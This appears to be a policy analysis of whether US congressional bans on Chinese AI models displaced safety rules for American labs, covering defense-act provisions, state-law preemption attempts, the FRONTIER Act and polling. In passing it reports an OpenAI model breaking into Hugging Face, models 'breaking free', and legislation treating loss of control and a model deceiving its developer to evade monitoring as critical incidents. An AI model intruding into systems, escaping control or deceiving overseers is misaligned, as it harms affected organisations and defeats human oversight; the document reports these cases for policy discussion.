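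### Comparing like with like in Congress

Congress has banned DeepSeek at the Pentagon and passed no general safety law for American labs. This is weak evidence that action on China has replaced rules for American labs, because the ban covers only government work, while a general safety law would cover the whole market. Most of the difference in how Congress treats the two disappears when rules of the same scope are compared.

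| | Chinese models | American labs |
|---|---|---|
| Government systems and contracts | Enacted: DeepSeek bans in sections 1532 and 6604 | Enacted: security rules for AI contractors and assessments of the Pentagon's AI |
| Private market | Not enacted: Hawley's import ban | Not enacted: FRONTIER Act, Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill |

The COINS Act, which Congress passed as part of the fiscal 2026 defense act, does not fit neatly into the table. It restricts private American investment in Chinese AI and other sensitive technologies but does not stop an American company from using a Chinese model.

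Congress also passed no general law on frontier models in 2023 or 2024, when there was no ban on Chinese models that could have replaced one. John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, got an AI accountability bill through committee in the last Congress, but it never became law. They were working on a successor in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Domestic bills were already stalling before R1, so their failure afterwards needs no new explanation.

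A simpler explanation for why the provisions on China passed is that they could go into the defense act, which Congress passes every year. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has been in that act, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. A ban on DeepSeek in military systems fits there, but a rule on what OpenAI may release to the public falls mainly to other committees, whose bills have to reach a vote on their own.

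### Duties on American AI contractors

The fiscal 2026 defense act also contains rules for American AI. The law firm WilmerHale contrasted it with President Trump's AI Action Plan, writing that the act was "not all gas, no brakes".

Section 1513 is the provision most likely to bind American labs. It requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI systems, covering threats such as insiders, tampering and "data poisoning" (corrupting the data a model learns from). The Pentagon must then apply them, through its contract rules or in a similar way, to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all won Pentagon AI contracts in the summer of 2025. Anthropic has since lost its place, but the standards would still apply to several frontier labs.

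Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. A team of officials must write a common framework for performance, testing, security and ethics by June 2027. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note two weaknesses: Congress set no minimum standard of performance, and a system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. The department might therefore not have to assess a very powerful model used by a few dozen specialists.

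Section 1535 creates a committee of senior defense officials to plan for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027 on guardrails and on what adversaries are doing. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, though the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it.

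These provisions count against the claim that action on China has entirely replaced rules for American labs, because Congress put rules for American suppliers in the same act as the DeepSeek ban. But they are much weaker than a safety law for frontier labs. Section 1513 mainly protects the Pentagon from hackers and spies, and officials must weigh each security benefit against how much it would slow AI down. Section 1533 puts duties on the Pentagon rather than on the labs, and none of these sections stops a company from releasing a dangerous model to the public.

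The Pentagon also had 30 days to remove DeepSeek but has two years to assess its other AI. People who believe action on China has replaced rules for American labs could reasonably see a difference in priorities. But part of the gap exists because deleting a named product is much easier than deciding how to test hundreds of systems.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's priorities may matter more than the statute's text. In a January 2026 strategy memo, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not do what its users intend. Kraus therefore doubts that the Pentagon will carry out the assessments as cautiously as the statute suggests. Less cautious assessments would weaken the rules for American AI, but the cause would be Hegseth's preference for speed, which doesn't depend on a DeepSeek ban.

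The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4784, again combines restrictions on Chinese AI with rules that apply to American developers. Section 1651 would extend the ban to ten more Chinese developers. A separate provision, just before section 1635, would require the Pentagon's AI contractors, most of which are American, to report incidents involving their systems, regardless of where the model weights came from.

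The Senate Armed Services Committee, which wrote the bill, opens its summary by warning of an "axis of aggressors" made up of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The committee still proposed new duties for American suppliers. Neither provision is law yet, and negotiators could keep one and drop the other.

### The attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025 Congress had two chances to remove state rules for American labs while it was acting against Chinese ones. It rejected both.

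The first was in the Republican tax and spending bill. In May the House passed a version that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate changed the proposal so that it used federal broadband money to pressure states, then voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it. The vote did not include a ban on Chinese models.

Republican leaders tried again in the defense act that December. MeriTalk reported that Trump and important Republicans in Congress supported the proposal, but that it met strong resistance from both parties. The final text left it out but kept the DeepSeek bans and the limits on investment in Chinese technology.

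The defense act is probably the best single piece of evidence against a trade. It was an obvious place for one, because members could have offered voters tough action on China and given the labs relief from state regulation in the same vote. The president wanted both, but Congress adopted the measures on China and left the states free to regulate.

Provisions aimed at China could fail too. The same negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers serve customers at home before selling abroad. It would have cost Nvidia money, while banning DeepSeek from the Pentagon cost American companies very little.

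StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* reported that Trump was planning to act without Congress. On December 11 he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained law.

The White House's later proposal could still produce the result critics fear. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it considers an interstate matter that affects foreign policy and national security. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that states would keep control over their own use of AI. Texas could therefore keep banning DeepSeek from state computers, while California might lose its law on frontier labs.

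If Congress adopted that plan without strong federal rules, states would be left restricting Chinese models but not American developers. This would result from a dispute over whether states or the federal government should regulate the labs. The White House wants to leave the state bans in place because they concern the states' own purchasing, and its proposal would also allow a state to ban its own purchases of Claude.

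### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal for American labs is the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Frontier labs would have federal duties in return, but the trade does not involve Chinese models.

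Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have replaced state rules with almost nothing. LawAI, the institute that published the analysis of the defense act, described the draft as a real compromise because he now accepted significant federal rules. LawAI opposed the draft as written but said that a similar bill with stronger federal powers and less sweeping limits on the states would be an "excellent first step".

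The frontier part became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and put more duties on larger companies. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines two important groups by their finances over the previous three years:

- A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan, and pay for an independent audit every year.
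- A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It also faces assessments by outside organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, autonomously carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping human control. The outside assessors would judge whether the company has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. There is no obvious way to measure this, and two competent assessors could easily disagree.

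The bill would have applied quite directly to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. It lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, along with theft of the weights and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. A company's published plan would have had to explain how it identifies and responds to such incidents, which would have made it harder to handle the Hugging Face incident privately.

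The response to the break-in also suggests that Kimi K3 did not take up all of Washington's attention. The FRONTIER Act appeared exactly a week after K3, and Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the OpenAI incident when she sponsored it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026).

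The bill has made little visible progress since then. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was seeking a September committee session and trying to add language to it on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Opponents of Obernolte and Trahan's bill gave domestic reasons. Roll Call reported that its limits on state laws had made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. In the Senate, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, cited a lack of time and other priorities. None of the members Roll Call quoted said that action against Chinese models had made the bill unnecessary.

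### Voluntary testing in 2026

Federal testing of American models was still voluntary in 2026. In March the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules. At the start of June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this a "pivot".

The order of events does not fit the claim that action on China has replaced rules for American labs. In June, the administration set up reviews of American models and temporarily restricted Anthropic's. It did not revive the idea of restricting private use of Chinese models until July, after K3. Its interest in both kinds of measures grew over the summer as models became better at hacking.

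But the reviews are a weak replacement for law. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, and that lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". Senator Josh Hawley welcomed the informal testing but told Roll Call that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". If anything has replaced mandatory tests for American labs, it is more likely these voluntary ones than the ban on DeepSeek. An official who opposes a testing law can say that the labs already cooperate, which is much more relevant than pointing to a ban on another company's model.

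### How politicians use China in the debate

China is nevertheless one of the most common reasons politicians give for leaving American labs alone. In September 2026, after new warnings from the industry, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. He said a moratorium on AI development would make the United States "lose our edge to China". He also said the companies did not need the government to tell them to slow down, so his objection probably extends to much milder rules, such as the audits in the FRONTIER Act.

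Trump's objections that week were different, and none depended on China having an AI industry. He called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The White House was also sceptical of strict requirements on companies when the June draft came out, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

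OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan comes closest to connecting the two policies. In it, the company warned about DeepSeek and asked for relief from state AI laws, arguing that China could benefit if American labs had to comply with burdensome ones. Critics are right to notice the combination, since a lab would benefit from lighter rules for itself and tougher treatment of a rival. But OpenAI asked for both without proposing to trade one for the other, and the states kept their power to regulate.

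Other politicians use China to argue for domestic rules. Houchin said that innovation and guardrails were "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". Trahan and Obernolte also promised their bill would keep the country competitive. One argument for this view is that a serious accident or a stolen model could set American AI back further than an audit would. Supporters of the bill have not shown this, nor have opponents shown that publishing a safety plan would end America's lead.

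Hawley is both hostile to Chinese AI and distrustful of American technology companies, and his record is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that action on China has replaced rules for American labs. He wrote the most severe bill against Chinese AI in January 2025 and the bill to test American models eight months later. In September 2026 he and his Democratic partner, Richard Blumenthal, were still pressing for a vote on domestic AI legislation (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

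A wider ban on Chinese models could weaken Johnson's argument, because American customers could no longer switch to them as easily. But it would not affect customers in other countries or a military race, so politicians who care mainly about those could keep making the same objection.

### What voters want

Polling gives little sign that voters would accept action on China as a replacement for domestic rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults, including large majorities in both parties, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

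Gallup asked people to weigh safety against speed, so its question tests the argument about racing China only indirectly. Some respondents might have answered differently if told that China would take the lead. The question also didn't mention Chinese models, and no well-known poll seems to have covered whether banning them would make people less interested in regulating OpenAI or Google.

A survey experiment could cheaply test whether action on China reduces public support for rules on American labs. A pollster could tell a random half of respondents that the government had banned Chinese models, then ask everyone whether American labs should have to pass safety tests. Lower support among those told about the ban would suggest that it makes voters feel the problem is under control, while equal support would suggest that they see two separate issues.

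### Evidence that would settle the question

Evidence about legislators is harder to get, because bills fail for many reasons that often go unrecorded. The negotiations over the fiscal 2027 defense act may provide some evidence. If the final text kept the wider ban on Chinese AI but dropped the duty on contractors to report incidents, it would fit the claim that action on China has replaced rules for American labs, but lobbying by contractors could produce the same text. An email or a negotiator's statement that one side had given up incident reporting to get the ban would be much stronger evidence.

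Individual members' records could also help show whether substitution has occurred. It would look more likely if several members who had sponsored safety bills for American labs lost interest in such bills soon after voting to ban Chinese models, while similar members who had voted against the ban did not. The comparison is needed because members' interest in AI also rises and falls with the news.

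A major new restriction would be a better test of the substitution claim than the DeepSeek bans, which were too narrow and undemanding to satisfy many people who worry about AI. Suppose the Commerce Department stopped American companies from hosting Kimi in 2027. If sponsors then withdrew from the FRONTIER Act and cited the new rule as their reason, that would be the first direct evidence for the claim. If they kept pushing for the bill and it failed over state preemption again, the hosting ban would be a poor explanation for the failure.
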